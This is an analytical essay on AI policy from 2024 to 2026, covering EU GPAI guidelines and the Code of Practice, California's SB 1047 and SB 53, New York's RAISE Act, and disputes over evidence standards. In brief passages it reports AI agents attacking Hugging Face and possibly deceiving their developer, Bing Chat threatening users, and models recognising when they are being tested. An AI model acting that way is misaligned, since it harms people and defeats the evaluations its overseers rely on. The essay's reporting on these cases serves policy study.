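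The European Commission (2025) said in its April consultation that the Joint Research Centre was supplying scientific evidence, and the Centre later stated that the expert pool's work had informed the guidelines. This documents the use of researchers' work, but the guidelines did not adopt the experts' main methods.

| Question | What the studies proposed | What the guidelines use |
|---|---|---|
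| Is it a GPAI model? | Tests of four cognitive abilities | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the kind of output |
| Is a modified model new? | A comparison of abilities, with compute as a possible proxy after experiments | More than one-third of the original model's compute |
| Does it have systemic risk? | Benchmark scores, safety tests and number of users | The Act's 10^25 presumption, with no new benchmark or user threshold |

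In April the Commission had suggested 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a GPAI model, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23 FLOP, and the model must also be able to generate language, images or video. The Act's preamble gives a billion parameters as a sign of generality. By the usual formula, training a model of that size takes 10^23 FLOP with about 17 trillion tokens and 10^22 FLOP with 1.7 trillion. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines list eight example models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

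The figure is an indicator, so a model above it that can only transcribe speech would not count. Using a figure makes the rule easy to apply, since a small developer can check with a calculator whether its model exceeds it. Burden and colleagues' tests would measure generality more directly, but they would cost more and might still produce odd results, as the scores for GPT-4o and Llama suggest.

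The rule for modified models is more questionable. Under the one-third rule reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, someone adapting the largest Llama 3.1 model would need about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to become the provider of a new model, which would cost about $13 million at Jack Clark's 2024 prices. Most companies that fine-tune models will never come close, and the rule is probably meant to spare them the paperwork. But a compute rule misses modifications that use little compute and make a model much more dangerous, such as removing its safety training. Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned against relying on compute before anyone had tested it.

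The studies may still affect later decisions. When they came out in October 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* that they could shape how the Commission enforces the Act. The guidelines also need periodic updates, which will give the Commission more chances to use the experts' methods.

### Testing and enforcement in 2026

By 2026 the AI Office's own staff were publishing research. Writing in a personal capacity, nine of them and two colleagues from the Joint Research Centre published a paper in *Science* on how much testing the EU may reasonably demand. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains that they applied the three steps of proportionality, a basic principle of EU law, to AI evaluations.

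A regulator who wants to know whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work would learn about as much from a €5,000 set of written questions as from a €50,000 set. The regulator would learn much more from a €2 million trial with volunteers.

1. *Suitability* asks whether a test tells the regulator enough about the risk. All three might pass.
2. *Necessity* compares tests that are about equally informative. The €50,000 set fails, because a cheaper one does the same job.
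3. *Balancing* weighs what a test reveals against its burden. The trial may be worth €2 million for a model close to a dangerous tier, but not for one far below it.

The method depends on knowing how informative each test is, which test developers rarely measure. The paper therefore recommends that they document both the value and the burden of their tests.

The Act also provides for a *scientific panel* of independent experts, which Commission rules adopted in March 2025 limit to 60 members. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the upper tier. This is a useful backstop for models like DeepSeek-V3, which are more capable than their compute suggests. Members must be independent of AI providers, which may rule out some of the people who know frontier models best.

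Companies that signed the code discuss how to apply it in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The taskforce can settle practical questions quickly, but it also gives the regulated companies another chance to shape what vague terms mean.

The Commission has been able to enforce the GPAI rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has so few evaluation staff that it has to choose its cases carefully. LawAI noted in its report for 2025 that Meta had reportedly offered one researcher €190 million, more than the AI Office's annual budget. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, who had advised on the code, urged the European Parliament to strengthen the office.

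The rules have begun to shape research in turn. GovAI expects much of its risk-management work in 2026 to address how companies can comply with the laws of the EU, California and New York.

### Objections to the code and the replies

Some critics object that nobody elected the drafters. Schaake was a former MEP, but the other chairs and vice-chairs were mostly academics and policy researchers. Elected legislators did choose this procedure, and the Commission and a board of national representatives approved the result. This answers the objection well on technical matters such as how to run a test, but less well on whether discrimination belongs on the compulsory list, which is a political choice. The drafters' independence is a related worry, because Rajkumar, a vice-chair for risk mitigation, was working for Anthropic, one of the signatories, within months of the code's publication. This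 does not show that he favoured the company while drafting, but a waiting period would have avoided the question.

Civil-society groups thought the drafters had conceded too much, especially on fundamental rights and outside testing. Defenders reply that a voluntary code needs signatories, and that a stricter one would have attracted fewer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed.

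Companies made the opposite complaint. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta's concern about scope has some basis, since the code's detailed instructions on tiers and outside evaluators do not appear in Article 55. But much of the burden was not new, because most leading developers already had safety frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so its objections were evidently not to the safety duties. Mistral signed the whole code despite asking for a pause.

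Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act, and the Commission has warned that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information.

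## 2024 to 2025: California's expert report and the law that followed

California's State Assembly passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, on 28 August 2024, while the EU was preparing to appoint experts to write its Code of Practice. The vote was 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later and asked three scholars for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that drew on their report.

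### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to adopt a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to assess the risks, submit to outside audits, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen compliance. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

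Researchers disagreed about the bill. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, sponsored it through its lobbying arm. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported it in a joint letter, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown duty would discourage the open models that universities depend on. The final bill partly addressed her second objection by applying the shutdown duty only to models under the developer's control. The Chamber of Commerce and several large AI companies also opposed the bill.

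Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

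These objections are hard to satisfy together, because covering small models would have brought in many more companies, including the kind of innovators Newsom wanted to protect. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This describes the safety plan fairly but leaves out the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models.

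Newsom agreed with the bill's sponsors that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone. He wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

### How the working group produced its report

A governor who commissions a report chooses the experts and the question, but the experts decide what to recommend. Neither the governor nor the legislature has to follow their advice. Commissioning a report gives officials expertise their own staff lack. It can also give them political cover, since legislators may trust a panel of scholars more than they trust lobbyists.

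Newsom announced the commission on the day of the veto. He chose Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. That December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models described the plan in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). The three would review the research, circulate a draft by the end of March, collect comments, and publish a final version by summer.

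They kept to that schedule, publishing the draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), they received more than 60 submissions. Universities, businesses and civil-society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

The group included people from both sides of the argument over SB 1047, which made it harder for either side to dismiss the result. Li had opposed the bill, while Bengio and Lessig, who reviewed the draft, had supported it. Many of the same researchers were also advising the EU. The vice-chairs for the EU's Code of Practice included Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers; Anka Reuel, who helped write and edit it; and Markus Anderljung, who reviewed it. Similar ideas in the two documents therefore don't independently confirm each other.

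Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse or oppose any bill. They also left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres.

### What changed after the comments

The final version contains new evidence of risk, a discussion of free-speech law, and more on how state rules fit with federal ones. That last topic had become urgent because, as Government Technology noted, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation when the report came out.

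The working group summarised the comments without naming who had sent them, so its summary does not show who persuaded it of what. However, LawAI published its submission, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which quotes the draft and requests changes on three subjects. The final text shows which of those changes the working group made.

On *thresholds*, LawAI wanted more emphasis on keeping legal definitions up to date. It warned that better algorithms and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, would make a fixed compute threshold obsolete. The final version puts more emphasis on updating and adds both examples. But many other commenters had also asked for adaptable thresholds, so the revision cannot be credited to LawAI alone. LawAI also proposed four further tests for a good threshold, such as how hard it is to evade,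 but the working group did not add them.

Weil and colleagues objected to a passage on liability suggesting that insurance could make companies take account of the harm they cause. They argued that companies that never expect to pay for that harm have little reason to insure against it. The passage did not change, but they had more success with a warning against "safe harbours", rules that would shield AI companies from lawsuits in return for modest safety steps. The final version has a new footnote saying that the safe harbour it recommends is for outside researchers, not developers.

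On *whistleblowers*, the draft gave the example of risky conduct that violates company policy but breaks no law. LawAI feared that legislators would protect only employees who reported a breach of company policy, which would reward companies for having weak policies. It suggested wording from federal law about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The working group kept its own wording, but SB 53 protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger". The bill's drafters may have taken the phrase from LawAI or directly from the federal statute, which is well known to employment lawyers.

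LawAI later wrote that it had recommended substantive changes and was satisfied with the final report. The comparison supports this modest claim.

### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence for a policy can come from history, modelling and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, as well as from harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. The working group drew on three cases.

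The working group concluded from the history of the internet that safety is easier to build in early. Early internet engineers designed for a small, trusted community, and the basic design stayed the same even though researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its weaknesses were very hard to remove.

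Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but paid for public statements that emphasized doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release documents and led to a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

Oil companies had good forecasts of global warming decades ago. A 1968 study for their trade association expected carbon dioxide levels to rise by a quarter by 2000, yet the industry emphasised uncertainty in public. The working group thought this showed why outsiders should check a company's assessment of its own risks.

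Some commenters found the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety policies and test results. The working group replied that it was not attributing the same motives to those companies. A more serious problem is that the warnings proved right in all three cases. The cases are therefore evidence of the harm delay can cause, but not of how often early warnings are false alarms.

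### What the working group recommended

The working group addressed *transparency* first, relying on a 2024 index, also led by Bommasani, that scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for safeguards and 15 per cent for how people were using their models. The working group wanted more disclosure about all three, and about training data, security and testing before release.

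The working group also wanted third-party assessment, because disclosure helps less if nobody can check it. Thousands of outside researchers can find problems that a company's own staff would miss, and they do not depend on the company for their pay. But many developers' terms of service prohibit outside testing, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access or face legal action. The group therefore recommended a safe harbour for researchers who test models in good faith.

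*Whistleblower protection* can help bring out information that a company chooses not to disclose. Most existing whistleblower laws protect employees who report a crime or other violation. Few laws govern frontier models, so an employee could see something very dangerous that was legal. The working group therefore suggested also protecting employees who report risks in good faith.

The expert report's proposal for *incident reporting* drew on aviation and medicine. Developers would have to report certain harmful events, and users could report them voluntarily. The report advised starting with a short list of events, because officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. It also warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

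Finally, the working group proposed three questions for choosing a legal threshold: how early developers can know that the law covers them, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. Like Heim and Koessler, the group thought compute worked best as an initial filter and should not be used alone. It also advised against general measures of company size, such as headcount, since small firms can build very capable models.

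### How much of the report reached SB 53

| Recommendation | In SB 53? | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | Adopted | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Disclose testing before release | Adopted | Large developers publish summaries with each new model |
| Disclose data sources and how people use models | Left out | No such duty |
| Outside assessment | In part | Large developers describe their approach to outside assessment but need not commission any |
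| Safe harbour for researchers | Left out | No such protection |
| Whistleblower protection | In part | Covers dangers that break no law, but only for staff who handle the risk of serious incidents |
| Incident reporting | Adopted | Developers must report; the public may |
| Do not rely on compute alone | In part | Compute decides who is covered, and revenue decides who has the heavier duties |
| Keep thresholds up to date | In part | Officials recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them |

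The wording of SB 53 shows that its drafters used the report. In AGORA's copy, several findings repeat the working group's principles almost word for word. The law also directs the Department of Technology to consider the working group's three questions: how early a developer can know its status under the law, how simple that status is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes the bill as an attempt to implement some of the group's recommendations.

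The working group listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key tools for transparency. The legislature copied the sentence into its findings but left out third-party evaluations. The final law also omits a requirement for annual independent audits that, according to LegiPlex, was in an earlier version of the bill.

Some of SB 53 came from sources other than the report. Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, introduced the bill ten weeks before the draft report came out, and it already protected whistleblowers by the time LawAI commented in April. SB 1047 had included written safety plans and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which SB 53 revived. The report's clearest contributions were the three questions about thresholds and an approach based on disclosure, which the governor could accept after vetoing SB 1047.

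### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 imposes some duties on all frontier developers, which it defines as those with a model above its compute threshold. It imposes heavier duties on large frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A *large* frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the weights from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days.

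Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow enough that theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, injury, or harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic. The working group had advised starting with a short list of reportable incidents, but this one leaves out thefts that officials would probably want to know about before anyone gets hurt.

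Under the law's final text, as posted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it would not face these fines if it failed to do so. Whistleblowers at either kind of company can sue over retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

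### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and moved the text much closer to SB 53. The act now applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's requirements begin on 1 January 2027.

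### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies must now publish safety frameworks and model reports, as the National Law Review explains. The first official summaries are not due until 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblower reports. Outsiders can read what companies disclose, but they cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether officials acted on them.

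Some frontier models have already fallen below the law's compute threshold, and its definition of an incident may exclude the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Because the attack caused no known deaths or injuries, it would probably count in California only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's code does not have this gap in its definition of an incident.

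### Too weak or too costly?

Critics who think SB 53 is too weak doubt that disclosure changes behaviour. Weil and colleagues made this argument about the draft report, using its own example of climate change. They pointed out that the public has understood the basic science for decades, but this has not been enough to change what oil companies do. They thought AI companies would take enough care only if made to pay for the harm they caused. The AI Whistleblower Initiative judged that the report's whistleblower proposals fell short of international best practice.

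The fines support this criticism. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and far less for the largest developers. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Besides requiring disclosure, SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework or to make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also leaves other legal duties in place, so victims can still sue, and a company's published promises may help them show that it was careless. But because the company writes its own framework, it can avoid violations by promising little, or by weakening a promise and publishing its reasons. The law's effect therefore depends largely on whether journalists, researchers and customers read these documents and object.

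Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed SB 53. Some respondents to the draft report had warned about the cost of compliance and different rules in each state. The working group replied that developers already produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it should cost little. SB 53 also accepts an existing model card, the document many companies publish with a release, if it contains the required information. The Justice Department estimated that it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff for a version of the bill that would have required it to review incident reports.

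Another objection is that forcing companies to speak may violate the First Amendment. The working group noted that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure law if the required information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A model's release date clearly meets that test, but a requirement to disclose a company's assessment of catastrophic risk would be easier to challenge because the assessment involves more judgment.

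SB 53's sponsors argued that the bill required very little beyond what large developers were already doing. That is a good response to concerns about cost, but it also means the law may change little at the most open companies. It matters more for developers that disclose less, and for any that might otherwise stop publishing when a competitor stops.

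## 2024 to 2026: how much evidence lawmakers should wait for

Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement on what legislators should know before passing such a law. They wrote that for "highly committal policy" the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The 17 included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill and whom Newsom soon asked for advice.

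A high standard of evidence makes the evidence dilemma worse, because legislators may not get clear proof of a severe harm until it happens. But acting early can also be a mistake. Suppose a legislature bans any model that scores above 80 per cent on a written biology test. If the test turns out to measure textbook knowledge rather than laboratory skill, the ban will keep useful models from students and doctors without stopping an attacker. Since 2024, researchers have argued about which mistake legislators should worry about more.

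### The demand for evidence and the charge of delay

Bommasani and colleagues presented their position as a middle way between strong regulation of extreme risks and no regulation. They wanted more research on marginal risk, more disclosure by developers, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real harm. They also proposed agreeing in advance on a blueprint that would match possible developments to policy responses. People who disagree about how soon a model will be able to design a pathogen might still agree on what the government should do when one can.

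Some observers found the timing of such calls suspicious. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted in 2024 that demands for "evidence-based policy" had suddenly multiplied and that many came from critics of SB 1047. The demands implied that legislators should ignore catastrophic risks until somebody had demonstrated them.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence but argue that the existing stock of it leans towards problems that are easy to study and facts that companies choose to reveal. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers can also spot openly hostile statements about a group of people much more easily than the subtle associations that models keep after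 safety training. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to postpone regulation, and that AI companies now employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. Five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several technology firms, had company ties that it did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. A legislator would want to know about these ties, though they do not make the statement's argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels has the same weakness as the historical comparison in California's report, since it uses only cases in which the warnings proved right.

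Businesses cite so little evidence in their comments to federal agencies that Tran and colleagues suggest industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic. The low citation rate is well documented, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a company describing its own products may see no need to cite sources.

### Rules that make developers produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a disclosure rule sooner, because the rule will supply some of the missing information.

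SB 1047 required safety plans, which is a process requirement, and prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models, which is a substantive one. SB 53 kept the safety plans but dropped the prohibition.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would generate evidence, including a register of frontier models, internal and outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, records of computing use, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the US federal government only one, a public institute that studies AI risks. California's SB 53 has since added versions of at least five for developers.

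By July 2025 the two camps' positions were close. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) announced a paper in *Science* by 20 scholars. They were the 17 from the 2024 statement and three who had led or written California's report. This time the scholars acknowledged that others had used the language of evidence to justify inaction, citing tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to tell the public more about safety, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also disclosed that several of them had roles at companies.

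Both groups therefore support rules that make developers produce evidence. They have not settled how much evidence would justify a ban or a licence. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding is a legitimate, though not decisive, argument for delaying substantive rules.

Critics of process rules object that the paperwork may burden developers and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if legislators found the information persuasive. The second reply is convincing, but the first is weaker for new companies that have made no such promises. Another practical difficulty is that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court. Casper and colleagues would counter this by letting courts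 compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, so that a company with suspiciously thin records would look careless.

### From separate studies to scientific agreement

Legislators may still not know what is true after more studies are published. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. Suppose three teams test whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work, and only two find that it does. The teams have generated evidence, and a reviewer who compares their methods and explains the conflicting results has synthesised it. Experts have formed a consensus once they generally agree on what the studies show and what remains uncertain. Even then, legislators have to decide how much cost or danger to accept.

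The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known synthesis. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They included work that had not been peer-reviewed, since leaving it out would have excluded much recent AI research. They judged each source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it described its methods, limitations and opposing views. This approach keeps the synthesis up to date but relies heavily on the writers' judgment.

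The 2025 edition described harms AI was already causing, including scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations. Evidence was only partial for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts disagreed most about these risks.

For the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating a new United Nations panel. More than 100 experts contributed. The main findings included these:

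- Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Models more often recognised when someone was testing them, so tests before release had become less reliable.
- AI had no visible effect on total employment, but demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing.
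- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

The finding about tests is a problem for both sides of the evidence dispute, because the remedy they share depends on testing. The finding about programming shows how quickly a synthesis can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025. By November 2026, METR was measuring public models on tasks of up to 27 hours, though it counted a model as able to handle tasks of a given length if it succeeded half the time.

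The EU and countries including China nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the report. The published list of nominating countries does not include the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords recommending the report to policymakers. The writers kept control of the text. Officials' use of the report is documented in the sense that they asked for it and helped review it, but this does not show that any US or EU rule changed as a result.

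### The UN panel

The United States opposed the UN's version, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with only the US and Paraguay against. The US called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The EU's member states welcomed the panel and asked its members to protect its independence.

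In its preliminary report that July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the evidence dilemma in nearly the same terms as the *International AI Safety Report*. This is not independent confirmation, because Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, at least two other members had been senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for the point. The panel covers more subjects than the Safety Report, including health, education, languages and children's rights, but its mandate excludes military AI.

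The report contributes most to this dispute by listing what scientists do not yet know. The panel found that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the size of the resulting risk was poorly understood. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence on how well they work. Legislators who wait for proof of harm therefore also have little evidence that their preferred remedy would help.

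The panel describes its mandate as scientific, not political, and members did not have to endorse every point. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That advice goes further than the panel's findings, which do not say which rules governments should adopt. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

### A conference that works like the climate panel

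Bommasani wrote his proposal before the UN panel existed. He considered the Safety Report a good synthesis but thought nobody was building consensus on AI policy. He wanted NeurIPS, an AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to build it.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from among them to balance regions and disciplines. The authors seek agreement through discussion, without voting, and express any remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

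Bommasani suggested that NeurIPS start with a standing working group, a special category for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. One suitable question would be which tests count as "state of the art". The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to meet that standard but doesn't define it. Scientists could answer much of that question, but how much testing companies should pay for is a political choice.

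Critics could object that AI researchers disagree too much and that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure it. He acknowledges that NeurIPS gets much of its funding from AI companies and proposes to manage this through the conference's conflict-of-interest rules.

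Two other difficulties are more serious. First, as Bommasani himself notes, the search for consensus has led the IPCC to focus on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones, and AI experts disagree most about extreme outcomes. Second, governments commission the IPCC's work and approve its summaries, which is a large part of why officials treat those summaries as settled, and governments have no such role in a conference. NeurIPS could probably produce a respected list of good tests, but it would find it much harder to get governments to use them.

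### A number for biological risk

Governments considering safeguards against biological misuse need to know roughly how large the risk is. In work that GovAI summarises in its annual report, Luca Righetti used past cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events to estimate that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

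The estimate does not predict 12,000 deaths in a typical year. In most years nobody would die, and in a rare year a great many people would. The severity that the figures imply follows from dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability:

12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

The table varies the two assumptions that matter most and holds the starting probability at 0.15 per cent. The middle cell matches Righetti's estimate, apart from rounding.

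| Deaths per epidemic | Extra deaths a year if the chance rises to 0.5% | If it rises to 1.0% | If it rises to 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 350 | 850 | 1,850 |
| 1.4 million | 4,900 | 11,900 | 25,900 |
| 10 million | 35,000 | 85,000 | 185,000 |

The highest cell is more than 500 times the lowest, and none of these inputs is absurd. Righetti's assumption that AI would enable another tenth of science graduates to make a complex virus is also uncertain, because a model that answers laboratory questions well may not help them do the laboratory work. The estimate would be higher if AI helped attackers discover new viruses, and lower if developers or governments put safeguards in place. The broad agreement from outside experts and forecasters is only mildly reassuring, because they were reviewing Righetti's report and may have anchored on his figures.

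The estimate also shows that legislators would learn very little by waiting for an attack. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5 per cent if the annual risk is 0.15 per cent, and still 90.4 per cent if it is 1.0 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, still put the chance of the higher one at about 48 per cent. Useful evidence therefore has to come from tests, laboratory trials and expert judgment.

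Expert judgment can also be wrong. In a separate GovAI forecasting project, experts did not expect language models to pass certain capability levels until after 2030, but the models turned out to have passed them already. This is a reason to distrust slow timetables, as well as precise forecasts in either direction.

### Can anyone repeat the research?

The evidence legislators get may also be wrong. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, warn that AI researchers publish quickly under weak standards, so officials struggle to tell sound findings from flukes and companies can more easily exploit the confusion. Other sciences have had this problem. When a large project repeated 100 psychology studies, only 36 per cent produced a significant result in the same direction as the original. In cancer biology, a team set out to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50,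 and the effects were on average 85 per cent smaller than in the originals.

Their main example of the damage to policy is a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. It linked high public debt to slow growth, and governments used it to defend spending cuts. Other researchers later found errors in the calculations, and the claimed pattern did not hold up. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also repeat a claim that the paper supported the EU's public debt limit of 60 per cent of national income. That claim is doubtful, because EU governments had already agreed on the same figure in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992.

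The evidence of a similar crisis in AI is more indirect. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams counted how many NeurIPS papers mentioned GitHub, a site where researchers share code, and found that the number was rising but many papers still did not mention it. They acknowledge that a paper can share its code and still reach a false conclusion.

They recommend that researchers register their predictions before an experiment, use larger samples and publish negative results. GovAI has proposed a more specific remedy, the STREAM standard for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Better reporting would let a regulator see, for instance, whether a reassuring result came from a careful test or a hurried one.

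Officials already receive a lot of unreviewed research. Tran and colleagues found 921 different preprints in comments to US agencies, of which 401 had since passed peer review. The rest may still be sound, because many were recent and peer review takes time. An agency that ignored all preprints would miss much of the newest work on the models it had to regulate.

The usual reply to these concerns is that governments often act without scientific proof. Health officials may expect clinical trials, but finance ministries set budgets using economic forecasts that are frequently wrong. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco who had helped the company deny the dangers of smoking. Green later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay" and thought officials should do what was reasonable in the circumstances.

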